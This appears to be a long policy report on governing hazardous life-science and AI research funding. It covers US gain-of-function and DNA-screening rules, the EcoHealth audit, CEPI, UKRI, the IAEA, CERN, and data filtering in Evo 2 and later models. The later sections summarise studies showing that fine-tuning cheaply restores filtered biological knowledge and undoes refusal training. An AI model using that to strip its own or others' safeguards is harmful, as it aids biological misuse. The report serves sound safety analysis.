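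The rules cover AI even more narrowly. They apply to a proposal to make a pathogen that researchers designed with a model, but they don't prohibit building the model or designing the pathogen on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biology. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments. The funding ban therefore doesn't cover publishing an open biological model such as Evo 2 or general language-model work such as Ai2's project for NSF.

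### The rules in force in December 2026

The July policy is the government's current policy, but agencies have much to do before it is fully working. They had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the review body. NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance, but the policy itself sets the limit at 120 days in one section and 180 in another. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees and name a responsible official, and agencies have until the same date to put the new terms into grants.

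The suspension from 2025 stays in place until both the guidance and the review body exist. On 3 September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, which lists the agency's current rules, still described the flagged projects as paused. The July policy and NIH's notice of 28 July predate the autumn deadlines, so they don't show whether agencies met them. The health department's page on the policy, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, confirms that the 2024 policy is no longer in effect but doesn't report that the guidance has been issued or name the review body's members.

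Several older rules still apply alongside the new one. Federal regulations control who may possess or transfer the most dangerous agents, whoever pays for the work, and export controls can apply to materials and technical information. NIH's long-standing guidelines on genetic engineering require universities to report serious accidents and, since June 2025, to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. In August NIH proposed a broader biosafety policy to replace those guidelines and took comments until 19 October.

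### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

Biologists often order custom DNA online, and some now have benchtop machines that make it. A supplier can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. For years companies did this voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how the practice moved into government policy, with support from both parties and from companies that wanted the same requirements written into law.

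The government has regulated synthetic DNA by placing conditions on federally funded buyers. A 2024 framework set requirements for where these researchers get it, but the May 2025 order sent the framework back for revision along with the pathogen policy. A replacement came out on 5 November 2026. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from officially approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders (Wang, 2026, *US Introduces New Rules on Synthetic DNA*). The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, until 11 October 2027, so as of December 2026 not all of it applies yet.

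This design has an advantage over self-assessment because the researcher doesn't have to predict what a criminal might do with the work, and the supplier that checks the order has no stake in the research. It can also cover people without federal grants, because a supplier that wants federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen all its customers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes this will happen, and Hopkins expects a similar effect abroad, since foreign suppliers will want access to the American market.

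The experts Wang quotes welcomed the policy but identified gaps. It requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, and Esvelt worries that someone could get around the limit by splitting purchases among suppliers. The policy doesn't cover researchers without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rule on machines applies only to new ones, though many are already in use, and that people can modify a pathogen without buying synthetic DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work without a matching budget.

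A funder can't close most of these gaps through its grants. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening to all customers and that suitable legislative text already exists.

### How often does review change anything?

There is little evidence about the results of these reviews. The health department's special review, created in 2017, examined only three or four projects in its first five years, although NIH funds tens of thousands. The low number could mean that very dangerous experiments are rare, or that researchers and NIH staff seldom recognised them.

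Broad suspensions stop more projects than case-by-case review does. The 2014 funding pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. After the 2025 order, agencies paused 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *Why the New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, and some were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen.

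The 2024 policy's drafters thought the tuberculosis bacterium unsuitable for Category 1 review and expressly left it off the list, but roughly half of the projects that the 2025 order stopped involved it. Either the drafters had left a serious gap or the 2025 search was too broad. The second seems more likely because tuberculosis is treatable.

None of these figures measures how often a review led a researcher to choose a safer experiment, which is probably the best thing a review can do. The July policy requires the new body to publish its recommendations every year, with sensitive details removed. If those reports include changes to experimental plans as well as approvals and refusals, they would be far more informative than the current counts.

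### The EcoHealth audit

The best evidence about what happens after an award comes from one troubled grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied viruses passing from wildlife to people. In January 2023 the health department's inspector general published an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth, totalling about $8 million. EcoHealth had passed on $1.8 million to eight other organisations, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The auditors looked at how NIH and EcoHealth managed the money and the reporting, and did not try to establish where COVID-19 came from.

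NIH had decided that the research did not need the health department's special review because staff did not expect it to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. As a precaution, they added a grant condition requiring EcoHealth to stop the work and tell NIH immediately if a modified virus grew much better than expected. A funder might write a very similar clause for an AI model with unexpected abilities.

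The condition failed in practice. The auditors found that NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply. EcoHealth's progress report for the relevant year was almost two years late, and NIH did not follow up for most of that time. NIH concluded that an experiment had passed the growth limit only after the report arrived. EcoHealth said it had tried to file on time but was locked out of NIH's computer system, which NIH disputed.

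The audit found other faults by both EcoHealth and NIH. EcoHealth could not obtain the Wuhan laboratory records that NIH wanted, and it had charged about $89,000 in costs that the grants did not allow. NIH had ended one of the awards improperly in 2020, without giving a valid reason or explaining how to appeal. In January 2025, the health department imposed the strongest penalty, barring EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

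The July 2026 policy addresses some of this by requiring grantees to report a dangerous result within 24 hours and by setting stricter terms on foreign partners. But a deadline doesn't help if a grantee misses it and nobody at the agency notices, which is an administrative problem. The invented ministry from the first section would need someone whose job is to read the consortium's test results and ask for them when they are late.

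### Scientists' objections

Many scientists complain that the definitions are vague. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, said that the new policy could be either too lax or too strict, according to the article that Huxiu republished. The policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while work that "could potentially" have that outcome may go to review. It defines "has the potential" but not "substantial risk", so a researcher can't easily tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one. The policy also describes a mitigation plan as a way to prevent potential dangerous gain-of-function research, although it explains earlier how the government may fund such research under a mitigation plan.

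Earlier rules were similarly vague. Congress's auditors complained in January 2023 that the health department had not explained when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated". In response, the 2024 policy defined the phrase to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". It also included lists of agents, examples, and descriptions of vaccine and surveillance work that would usually be out of scope.

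The government justifies dropping the lists by arguing that they go out of date and miss new or engineered organisms. Its health department says the July policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single, clear one. A risk-based rule may well catch dangers that no list includes, but it's harder to apply consistently, and the agencies will have to provide guidance with the examples that the policy lacks.

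Another objection is that researchers will avoid useful work because they fear the rules. Gronvall said that the July policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for an outbreak. Even before the ban, COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators.

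NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, rejects the preparedness argument. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said that this research "does not protect us from pandemics" and that an accidental leak could cause one. The policy makes exceptions for medicines and vaccines, and allows a 30-day review for emergencies and national security. Those exceptions help projects that reach review, but they do less for a young scientist who picks another subject because they could lose five years of funding over a mistake. Such decisions are hard to count because they rarely leave a record.

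Other critics consider self-assessment too lenient. The researcher who decides whether a project needs a review would lose time and perhaps the grant if it did, and the university that checks the decision shares in the money. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, written during the government's 2022 review of its rules, found substantial gaps in American oversight. In September 2025, Reason reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology despite the order.

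Defenders of self-assessment argue that the researcher usually understands the experiment better than anyone else and is the first to see an unexpected result. Outsiders can't read every proposal in biology closely enough to replace that judgement. The July policy keeps self-assessment but adds written attestations, possible audits and heavier penalties for false answers. These should deter dishonest applicants but will do little about honest ones who have stopped noticing the risks of familiar work. A university committee is better able to notice those risks if some of its members come from outside the field. The policy encourages but doesn't require universities to include local residents and biosafety specialists.

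All these rules depend on federal money. A company that takes none can run an experiment that NIH would refuse, provided it obeys the laws on dangerous agents. The July policy does cover some privately funded work. A university with any federal life-science funding must assess all its life-science research, including work that a foundation or company pays for, and report risky projects every year. The government strongly encourages everyone else to make equivalent checks and warns that ignoring them may affect future applications. It accepts that stopping privately funded work altogether would take an act of Congress.

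## CEPI, the IAEA and CERN: safety and openness in founding documents

An international body can't rely on one country's laws as NIH does, so it can control misuse only through its founding text and the agreements it signs. The vaccine fund CEPI, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the physics laboratory CERN all spend public money on science meant to be shared, but they differ greatly in how closely they monitor what others do with it.

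### How CEPI pays for vaccines

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the British medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum launched it in 2017. Ebola had just killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and companies had seen little profit in finishing a vaccine before the outbreak.

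CEPI is a nonprofit association under Norwegian law, so no treaty binds its funders. Governments and foundations fund CEPI, which signs its own agreement with each recipient. CEPI asked its funders for $2.5 billion for its next five-year strategy. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* puts the strategy's full cost at $3.6 billion, of which CEPI already had $1.1 billion.

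Fair access is central to CEPI's purpose. Its policy is that vaccines should go first to people who need them in an outbreak, whether or not they can pay. This policy doesn't bind companies, so CEPI negotiates access terms in its funding agreements. For example, CEPI and CureVac's *Framework Partnering Agreement* (2019) has separate clauses on CureVac's obligations and on what happens in an outbreak, though the public copy is redacted.

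The agreements also let CEPI follow the work. One makes the recipient solely responsible for managing the project but sets up a Joint Monitoring and Advisory Group to review its activities, timetable and budget. The recipient must consider CEPI's comments in good faith. This does not give CEPI a veto, but CEPI would probably hear about a problem before the final report.

### CEPI's rules on misuse

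CEPI published its first *Biosecurity Strategy* in 2024, seven years after CEPI's launch. The strategy discusses accidental release and the deliberate misuse of science. CEPI's *Biosecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2025) set out work in five priority areas, and by February 2026 CEPI had a biosecurity policy for the projects it funds.

CEPI (2026) gives recipients a form for showing how they meet each of the policy's nine requirements. They list the laws that apply, supply sample risk assessments and describe their emergency plans. They must also fully describe any work that might produce a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential, so that CEPI can assess it. The US government now refuses to fund the most dangerous work of this kind, whereas CEPI asks recipients to justify it in its forms. For synthetic DNA, recipients sign to confirm that they use a suitable supplier, or tell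 CEPI that none is available.

A recipient may report partial compliance and ask for money to fix the shortcomings. This is a sensible way to reconcile safety with fair access, because a strict standard without funding would shut out laboratories in poorer countries, which are often closest to outbreaks.

The ninth requirement concerns AI. CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026) is a second form, for anyone who wants CEPI to fund an AI tool, including a language model, a biological model or an agent. Its questions about misuse are more direct than any in the AI funders' documents discussed earlier.

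Suppose a university team wants to build a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape people's antibodies. Vaccine designers could use the predictions to prepare for future variants, but an attacker could use them to choose mutations. On the form, the team first scores the marginal risk, which is whether an expert could do harm more efficiently, quickly or easily with the model than with existing tools, from 1 (no change) to 4 (a significant increase). The team then scores how much the model would help a non-expert, how autonomously it operates and how its benefits compare with its risks.

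A team that wants to make its tool fully open-source has to justify that. It also has to describe any filtering of the training data, the tests that its own staff and outsiders will run, and whether the budget covers them. CEPI may require an outside evaluation of a tool with high or uncertain risk. It may also require managed access, such as limiting use to approved researchers. CEPI's biosecurity and technical staff then accept the proposal, ask for more information, add oversight, refer it upwards or reject it.

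The form leaves a lot to judgement. The applicant supplies the scores, no particular score triggers an outside evaluation, and the overall rating has no formula. The form also doesn't require anyone to test the finished tool before publication, though CEPI could make that a condition. Both forms are blank templates, so they can't show how often CEPI has rejected a tool or restricted access to one.

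Managed access may conflict with the principle of fair access. A laboratory in Dhaka can download an open model on the same terms as one in Boston, but it might wait months for approval to use a restricted one. CEPI could reduce the problem by paying for a hosted service and for staff to process applications quickly. It would also need reviewers who don't become suspicious of applicants just because their institution is unfamiliar.

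CEPI has tried to get other funders to adopt similar checks. In 2024 it launched the Bio Funders Compact with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. According to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024), the other founding signatories were Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund. The commitments are voluntary. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) suggests that funders review proposals before funding them, including proposals for purely computational research with potentially harmful applications.

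### Wellcome and the UK research councils

British funders had asked about misuse on their application forms much earlier. *Managing Risks of Research Misuse* (2015) set out the joint position of the Wellcome Trust and two public research councils, BBSRC and MRC, which fund biology and medicine. The funders gave guidance to reviewers and funding committees, revised their standards of good practice, and required researchers to report new risks during a project. They would refuse an application with a serious risk that nobody could manage, but expected this to be extremely rare.

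The three funders wanted scientists to govern themselves. They worried about any limit on publication that threatened open communication, and thought publishing decisions should stay voluntary for the foreseeable future.

The two councils have since revised that statement without Wellcome, citing changes in engineering biology and AI. In *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, their parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), announced a new application question from early 2026. UKRI now issues the statement for everything it funds, and the current version, *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, dates from 2 June 2026.

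UKRI's examples of research with misuse risk include using AI to redesign disease-causing traits and "unrestricted access to predictive, computational and synthesis technologies" that could enable risky research. An open-weight biological model could easily fit that description. The statement applies whatever the funding mechanism, so it seems to cover grants of UKRI computing time as well as cash. But it covers tools only where they relate to biology or medicine, so it is less clear whether it covers a general language model with extensive virology knowledge.

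Under UKRI's statement, researchers must consider national and biological security, including their legal duties, before sharing findings, data or know-how. UKRI otherwise expects them to follow its open-research policies. It can require a formal risk assessment before work starts, make funding depend on a safety committee's review, or reserve the right to check risk management during the project. These would be grant conditions, but the statement gives UKRI no general power to approve each paper or model before release.

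UKRI also promises that declaring a risk won't count against applicants in funding decisions, as long as they have suitable precautions. This reduces the incentive to hide risks, a known weakness of self-assessment under the American rules.

Wellcome's separate *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* applies to all its grants and covers AI that could pose biological risks. Researchers must consider safer methods, justify riskier ones, assess each project before it begins and report significant changes in risk. Their institutions must show that they have considered the responsible use of tools such as AI-enabled biological design software. The policy covers the dual-use implications of publications but doesn't list a review before publication as a duty. Like CEPI, Wellcome will pay for some of the work, including training and, at institutions without them, staff to manage biological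 risks.

### What the IAEA's statute requires

The IAEA has much stronger powers. States created it in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Its statute is a treaty, and Article II requires the Agency to prevent military use of its assistance "so far as it is able".

Under Article XI, a member state that wants help with a nuclear project explains the project's purpose and extent to the Agency's Board of Governors, which may send experts to examine it. The Board considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the state has enough money and staff, and whether its health and safety standards are adequate. The project agreement, rather than the considerations that the article names, addresses misuse. In it, the state must promise not to use the help for any military purpose and must accept the relevant safeguards, which are the Agency's checks on nuclear material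 and facilities.

Article XII lets the IAEA examine a reactor's design, require operating records and progress reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" they need. If a state breaks its undertaking, the inspectors report to the director general, who informs the Board. The Board tells the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the Board can stop the assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment.

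The statute also promotes openness. Article VIII requires members to give the Agency the scientific information they develop with its help, and the Agency makes that information available to others. A state can therefore be subject to both inspections of its nuclear fuel and a duty to share what its scientists learn.

### One assistance project, step by step

The IAEA's *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979), also known as INFCIRC/267, sets out the Agency's detailed rules for technical assistance. Most assistance consists of experts, training and equipment, and most of it has nothing to do with weapons. But suppose a government in 1980 wanted equipment and advice for a small laboratory to make reactor fuel from uranium and plutonium.

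1. In August 1980 the Agency invites requests for 1982. The government has until 31 December to send a detailed one, and can ask the Agency for help in writing it.
2. Agency staff check whether the project falls in one of four sensitive areas: enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, making heavy water and handling plutonium. This one does. They then judge whether the help would make a "substantial contribution", considering the equipment, the information and the size of the project.
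3. In September 1981 the Agency and the government settle which requests have priority.
4. In November or December the director general presents the programme to a committee of the Board and identifies projects that may need safeguards.
5. In February 1982 the Board approves the programme. Before the Agency delivers the equipment, the government must have a safeguards agreement that covers the laboratory. If an existing agreement already does so, it needn't sign another.
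6. The laboratory must follow the Agency's safety standards and, where relevant, its advice on guarding nuclear material. The Board reviews the assistance every year, and nobody may modify a safeguarded project without the Board's prior approval.

The Agency has since moved to a two-year planning cycle, but the order of the steps remains instructive because the government accepts inspection before it receives the equipment, while the Agency can still refuse to send it.

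IAEA safety standards are normally advice to governments, but a state that accepts the Agency's help must apply them to the work it helps with. An AI funder could similarly require grantees to follow an evaluation standard that is otherwise voluntary.

The 1979 rules exempt the use of information that is freely available to the public, so no safeguards would have applied if the government had asked only for journal articles about plutonium fuel. The rules also normally exempt conferences, training courses and fellowships, although staff can refer a fellowship to the Board if it would contribute substantially to a sensitive project. The statute lists information among the things the Agency may safeguard, but in practice the Board didn't try to control access to publicly available information.

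### India's 1974 test

India's first nuclear test happened outside this system. In 1956, before the IAEA existed, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. The United States supplied heavy water, which allows such a reactor to run on natural uranium. Both were bilateral deals, not Agency aid.

India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained a right to inspect the reactor. The reactor started up in 1960, and India then built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974, India detonated a device made with that plutonium under the desert at Pokhran.

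The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. This was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and release gas. But a nuclear device for digging a canal works like a bomb, and Raja Ramanna, who had led the programme, said in 1997 that India's device had been a bomb.

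In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied technology for any explosion. Canada suspended its help within days of the test and ended cooperation in 1976. That could affect India's future projects, but India kept the reactor, the unused plutonium and what its scientists had learned.

The promise failed partly because it didn't define "peaceful" and partly because nobody had a right to check. The 1979 assistance rules address the definition by excluding research on, or development, testing or manufacture of, any nuclear explosive device, whatever its stated purpose. They also add inspection for sensitive projects. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group as well, and agreed to ask for similar commitments in their own deals.

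Inspection might not have stopped India, which could have refused the Canadian terms and built a reactor itself, more slowly. But inspectors at CIRUS would have had a good chance of noticing that plutonium was leaving civilian use, and Canada could have acted before the explosion. The acceptable-use policy of an open-weight model is also a promise without inspection.

Even the Agency's stronger powers have limits. In June 1994 its Board suspended all but medical assistance to North Korea, which had obstructed inspections under its general safeguards agreement. North Korea left the Agency within days. Under the statute, a state that withdraws remains bound by its project agreements, but those obligations are of little use if the state refuses to admit inspectors.

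### What CERN's convention forbids

CERN, in Geneva, runs the world's largest particle accelerator. Its member states fund it in proportion to their national income under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which entered into force in 1954. Article II says CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available.

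CERN therefore can't accept a defence ministry's contract to develop a weapon or run a secret military research programme. The article also confines it mainly to research on high-energy particles and cosmic rays, and related cooperation. This restriction probably reduces risk more than the military ban does, because findings about particles such as the Higgs boson have no obvious use to a terrorist. The founders kept the risk of misuse low through their choice of field, and the invented ministry could do the same.

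Like the EU's civil-use rule, the ban covers CERN's own work but not what others do with the results. An army may use a published CERN paper, and a weapons laboratory may hire a physicist who trained at CERN. The duty to publish has no exception for dangerous results. Member states may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security, but this exception doesn't allow CERN to withhold its own findings.

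The convention has no procedure for assessing a proposed experiment's misuse risk, no reviewer who can hold back a paper and no inspectors to check how results are used. Disputes between member states can go to the International Court of Justice. The CERN Council, where each state has one vote, can expel a member that fails in its obligations if two-thirds of all the members agree. Both remedies apply only to governments, and a company that built a missile guidance system from a published detector design would not have broken the convention.

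The article would be hard to weaken, because every member state must accept an amendment in writing. Other laboratories have less protection. DESY, a German physics centre, has its commitment to peaceful goals in its guiding principles. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, report that DESY's directors opened a discussion in June 2024 on whether to allow military research. Altmann and colleagues, who campaign to keep such commitments, also quote the international laboratory JINR in Russia, which declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". This is broader than CERN's rule because it covers how results are used, but readers of JINR's papers haven't agreed to follow it.

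### Contracts and open licences at CERN

CERN has more control over technology that it hasn't yet published. Its engineers develop magnets, detectors, electronics and software that companies may want. CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) prohibits transfer for military applications. Staff should tell CERN's technology-transfer experts about a promising invention and keep it confidential until the experts decide whether to protect it. The delay is for patenting rather than a security check, but it gives CERN time to offer the technology by contract.

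CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that a contract can prohibit military use, which publication alone cannot do. If a company signs such a contract for a CERN detector and then puts the detector in a weapon, CERN can pursue the company for breach. It has no contract claim against someone who learned about the detector from a journal and did the same.

CERN's two principles conflict when applied to software. CERN's *Open Source Software* sets the goal of releasing its software as open source wherever possible, under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. Those licences can't restrict how software is used, which is why BLOOM's licence doesn't qualify as open source, so they can't exclude armies. CERN can still refuse to write a program for a military customer, but it can't forbid military use of a program it has released under such a licence. When CERN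 put the original software for the World Wide Web in the public domain in 1993, defence ministries became as free to use it as everyone else.

CERN's transfer policy also favours openness by putting the spread of a technology ahead of revenue when the two conflict. That priority is admirable for a medical scanner but less reassuring for a technology with an obvious military market, so the choice between a contract and an open release affects more than licence fees. The policy's ban on military transfers should influence that choice, but its general principles don't include a test for which technologies are too sensitive to release openly.

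### Inspection works best on things that don't copy

| | CEPI | IAEA assistance | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Funding agreement with each recipient | Treaty, plus an agreement with each state | Treaty among member states |
| Who checks for misuse | The recipient, then CEPI staff and sometimes outside experts | Agency staff and, for safeguarded projects, inspectors | No dedicated reviewer |
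| Main sanction | Refusal of funding; later remedies depend on the agreement | End of aid, return of materials, report to the Security Council | Expulsion of a member state |
| Position on open results | Applicants must justify a fully open AI tool | No safeguards on public information | Results must be generally available |

CERN's convention and the IAEA's statute are both treaties, but only the IAEA's gives anyone a right to inspect. CEPI has no treaty, but it asks much more probing questions about misuse than CERN does. A funder can therefore get useful controls from an ordinary contract, as long as the contract states what the funder may check and what happens if a check finds a problem.

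The IAEA's inspectors also have an advantage that no contract could give an AI funder. Plutonium is a physical material that a laboratory can weigh, and it doesn't multiply in storage. Suppose the fuel laboratory in the earlier example begins the year with 6.0 kilograms, receives 2.0 and sends out 1.5. Its store should then contain:

6.0 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 6.5 kilograms

If inspectors measure 6.4 kilograms, they have to explain a 0.1-kilogram difference. It may be measurement error or dust left in the equipment, but they know how much to look for. The IAEA can also judge how serious a loss is, because it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for someone to make a first bomb. Seals and cameras make it harder to remove material between visits.

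The same calculation doesn't work for a model's weights, because copying them leaves the developer's inventory unchanged, and recovering one copy doesn't recover the others. The same is true of published scientific results, which is presumably why the 1979 rules didn't restrict them.

Viruses are somewhere in between. A laboratory can lock up and count its vials, but a thief needs only a trace of a virus to grow more, so even a small discrepancy in the count could matter a great deal. A published genetic sequence is as easy to copy as a model, but turning it into a virus still takes DNA, equipment and skill. CEPI's rule on DNA suppliers puts a check on obtaining the DNA.

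AI also has a physical step, training on chips, but it comes before the finished model exists. Chips are bulky and expensive, and supercomputing centres already record who uses them and for how long. A public funder can withhold the next block of chip-hours until it sees an evaluation, much as the IAEA can withhold equipment until a state accepts safeguards. The funder loses this control once the consortium has finished training and copied the weights elsewhere.

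## Evo 2: an open biology model with hazardous data left out

CEPI now asks applicants how they will filter the training data of a biological model. The Arc Institute had already faced that question with Evo 2, a DNA model it first released in February 2025. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* describes the institute as a research nonprofit in Palo Alto. Arc began in 2021 with more than $650 million from donors, including Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison also co-founded Arc and is an author of the Evo 2 paper so, as with Apertus, the funder and the developer are not fully separate.

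Evo 2 works much like a language model, but for DNA, which has an alphabet of four chemical letters. During training it repeatedly predicts the next letter in a genome. A model that does this well has learned which sequences are typical of living things. It can then flag an unusual mutation, which may be a sign of disease, or generate new sequences.

The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on about 9 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals, people and other organisms. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

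6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of what the larger Apertus model took. Arc built Evo 2 with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the AI company Goodfire and researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, the University of California, San Francisco and the University of Washington. They released the weights, code and training data under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Evo 2 is fully open. In *Evo 2*, a March 2026 statement marking the paper's publication in *Nature*, Arc reports more than 100,000 downloads of the models and over 48,000 of the dataset.

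Arc's best-known result with Evo 2 also shows why the training data matter. Scientists used an adapted version to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. According to Forkast, researchers at Johns Hopkins University warned in a commentary in *Science* that the work raises urgent safety and security questions.

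### What Arc left out, and how it checked

Before training, the team removed the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals, plants and fungi. The team kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The exclusion is broad, since most plant viruses are no danger to anyone. But biologists already classify viruses by host, so the team could apply it without judging thousands of viruses one by one.

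In its launch statement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Arc credited Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and her laboratory with helping the team develop the model responsibly. She and Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, co-wrote the paper. Neither of Arc's statements mentions an outside body that could have blocked the release, so it appears from them that the exclusion was voluntary.

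The team then tested whether Evo 2 was actually bad at what it had not been taught, in three ways:

- They measured how well it predicted the DNA of human viruses. A model that has learned nothing does no better than guessing among four letters.
- They asked it to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins and compared its answers with laboratory measurements.
- They tried to get it to generate proteins from disease-causing viruses.

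Arc Institute reports that the exclusion weakened the model on the first two tests and that the generated proteins were "effectively random". Its statement includes no scores. The results also lack a proper baseline, because Arc did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included. A low score could partly reflect how hard viruses are to model, since they mutate quickly and vary widely.

### Whether the exclusion lasts

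Several studies, including *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, have found that further training can restore at least some of the capabilities Evo 2 lost when hazardous data was excluded, and that this no longer takes a specialist.

Two of the model's authors, Hernandez-Boussard and Pannu, helped to document the weakness in some of this later work. Arc doesn't discuss the weakness in its March 2026 statement. It acknowledges only in general terms that future models will need more safety work as they become more capable.

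GovAI still thinks Evo 2's misuse risk is most likely low, even without the safeguard, because other public biology models already outperform it and so it adds little risk. That reassurance does not extend to the field as a whole, since one careful developer can do little if a stronger model without any data exclusion is free to download. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes biosecurity researchers warning that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments".

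### Deep Ignorance: filtering a language model

A language model needs a different kind of filter, because dangerous biology is scattered through ordinary text and has no label such as "infects eukaryotes". EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute built such a filter and trained models from scratch to test it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on the filtered text with one trained on all of it, a baseline that Arc did not have. It also compares filtering with safeguards that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests or trying to remove knowledge from it.

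The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on everything else. They also resisted tampering far better than models with safeguards added afterwards. Restoring the missing knowledge took up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps can often undo the other safeguards. This makes sense because a filtered model has to learn knowledge that a model taught to refuse still has.

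The difference looks less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that restoring the knowledge would cost less than $100 in computing time. They add that this assumes the attacker already has a suitable collection of text, and that some people would not know how to carry out the training. For an amateur, finding and recognising the right material could be by far the harder part. A filter therefore protects better against the home attacker in the Swiss tests than against a trained biologist.

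Filtering also didn't stop a model from using information it is given. If a user pastes a technical paper into the prompt, or connects the model to a search engine that finds one, the model can answer questions about it. This matters more as developers give open models better search and software tools, which the Swiss team plans to do with Apertus.

Even so, the method would suit the developers of Apertus, OLMo and Prelude, none of whom lists a filter for hazardous science. Filtering costs little compared with the training run, but it also removes some harmless biology, and a university would have to weigh that loss against the needs of its students and researchers.

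### Follow-up studies in 2026

Two studies from 2026 looked for ways to remove hazardous knowledge with less loss. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models. Ethan Roland and colleagues tried confining hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. A developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users, without paying for two training runs. This is attractive for a public funder because vaccine researchers could use the full version through a hosted service while everyone else downloads the reduced one, though somebody has to guard the full weights.

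Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran the comparison that Evo 2 lacked. They trained ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing parts of proteins, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The work ran on Isambard-AI, one of the public supercomputers in Britain's AI Research Resource, so public computing time can be used to test safeguards as well as to build models.

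One of their tests measured how well a model ranks mutations by their effect, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with laboratory results and 0 is no relationship. These are the average improvements as they moved from the smallest model to the largest:

| Proteins tested | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

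The filtered models gained only about a third as much on viral proteins and lost almost nothing on other proteins. But the effect was uneven, and in the largest model the researchers could be confident of a drop only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. They had only a few sets of measurements for some other families, so they may have missed real effects.

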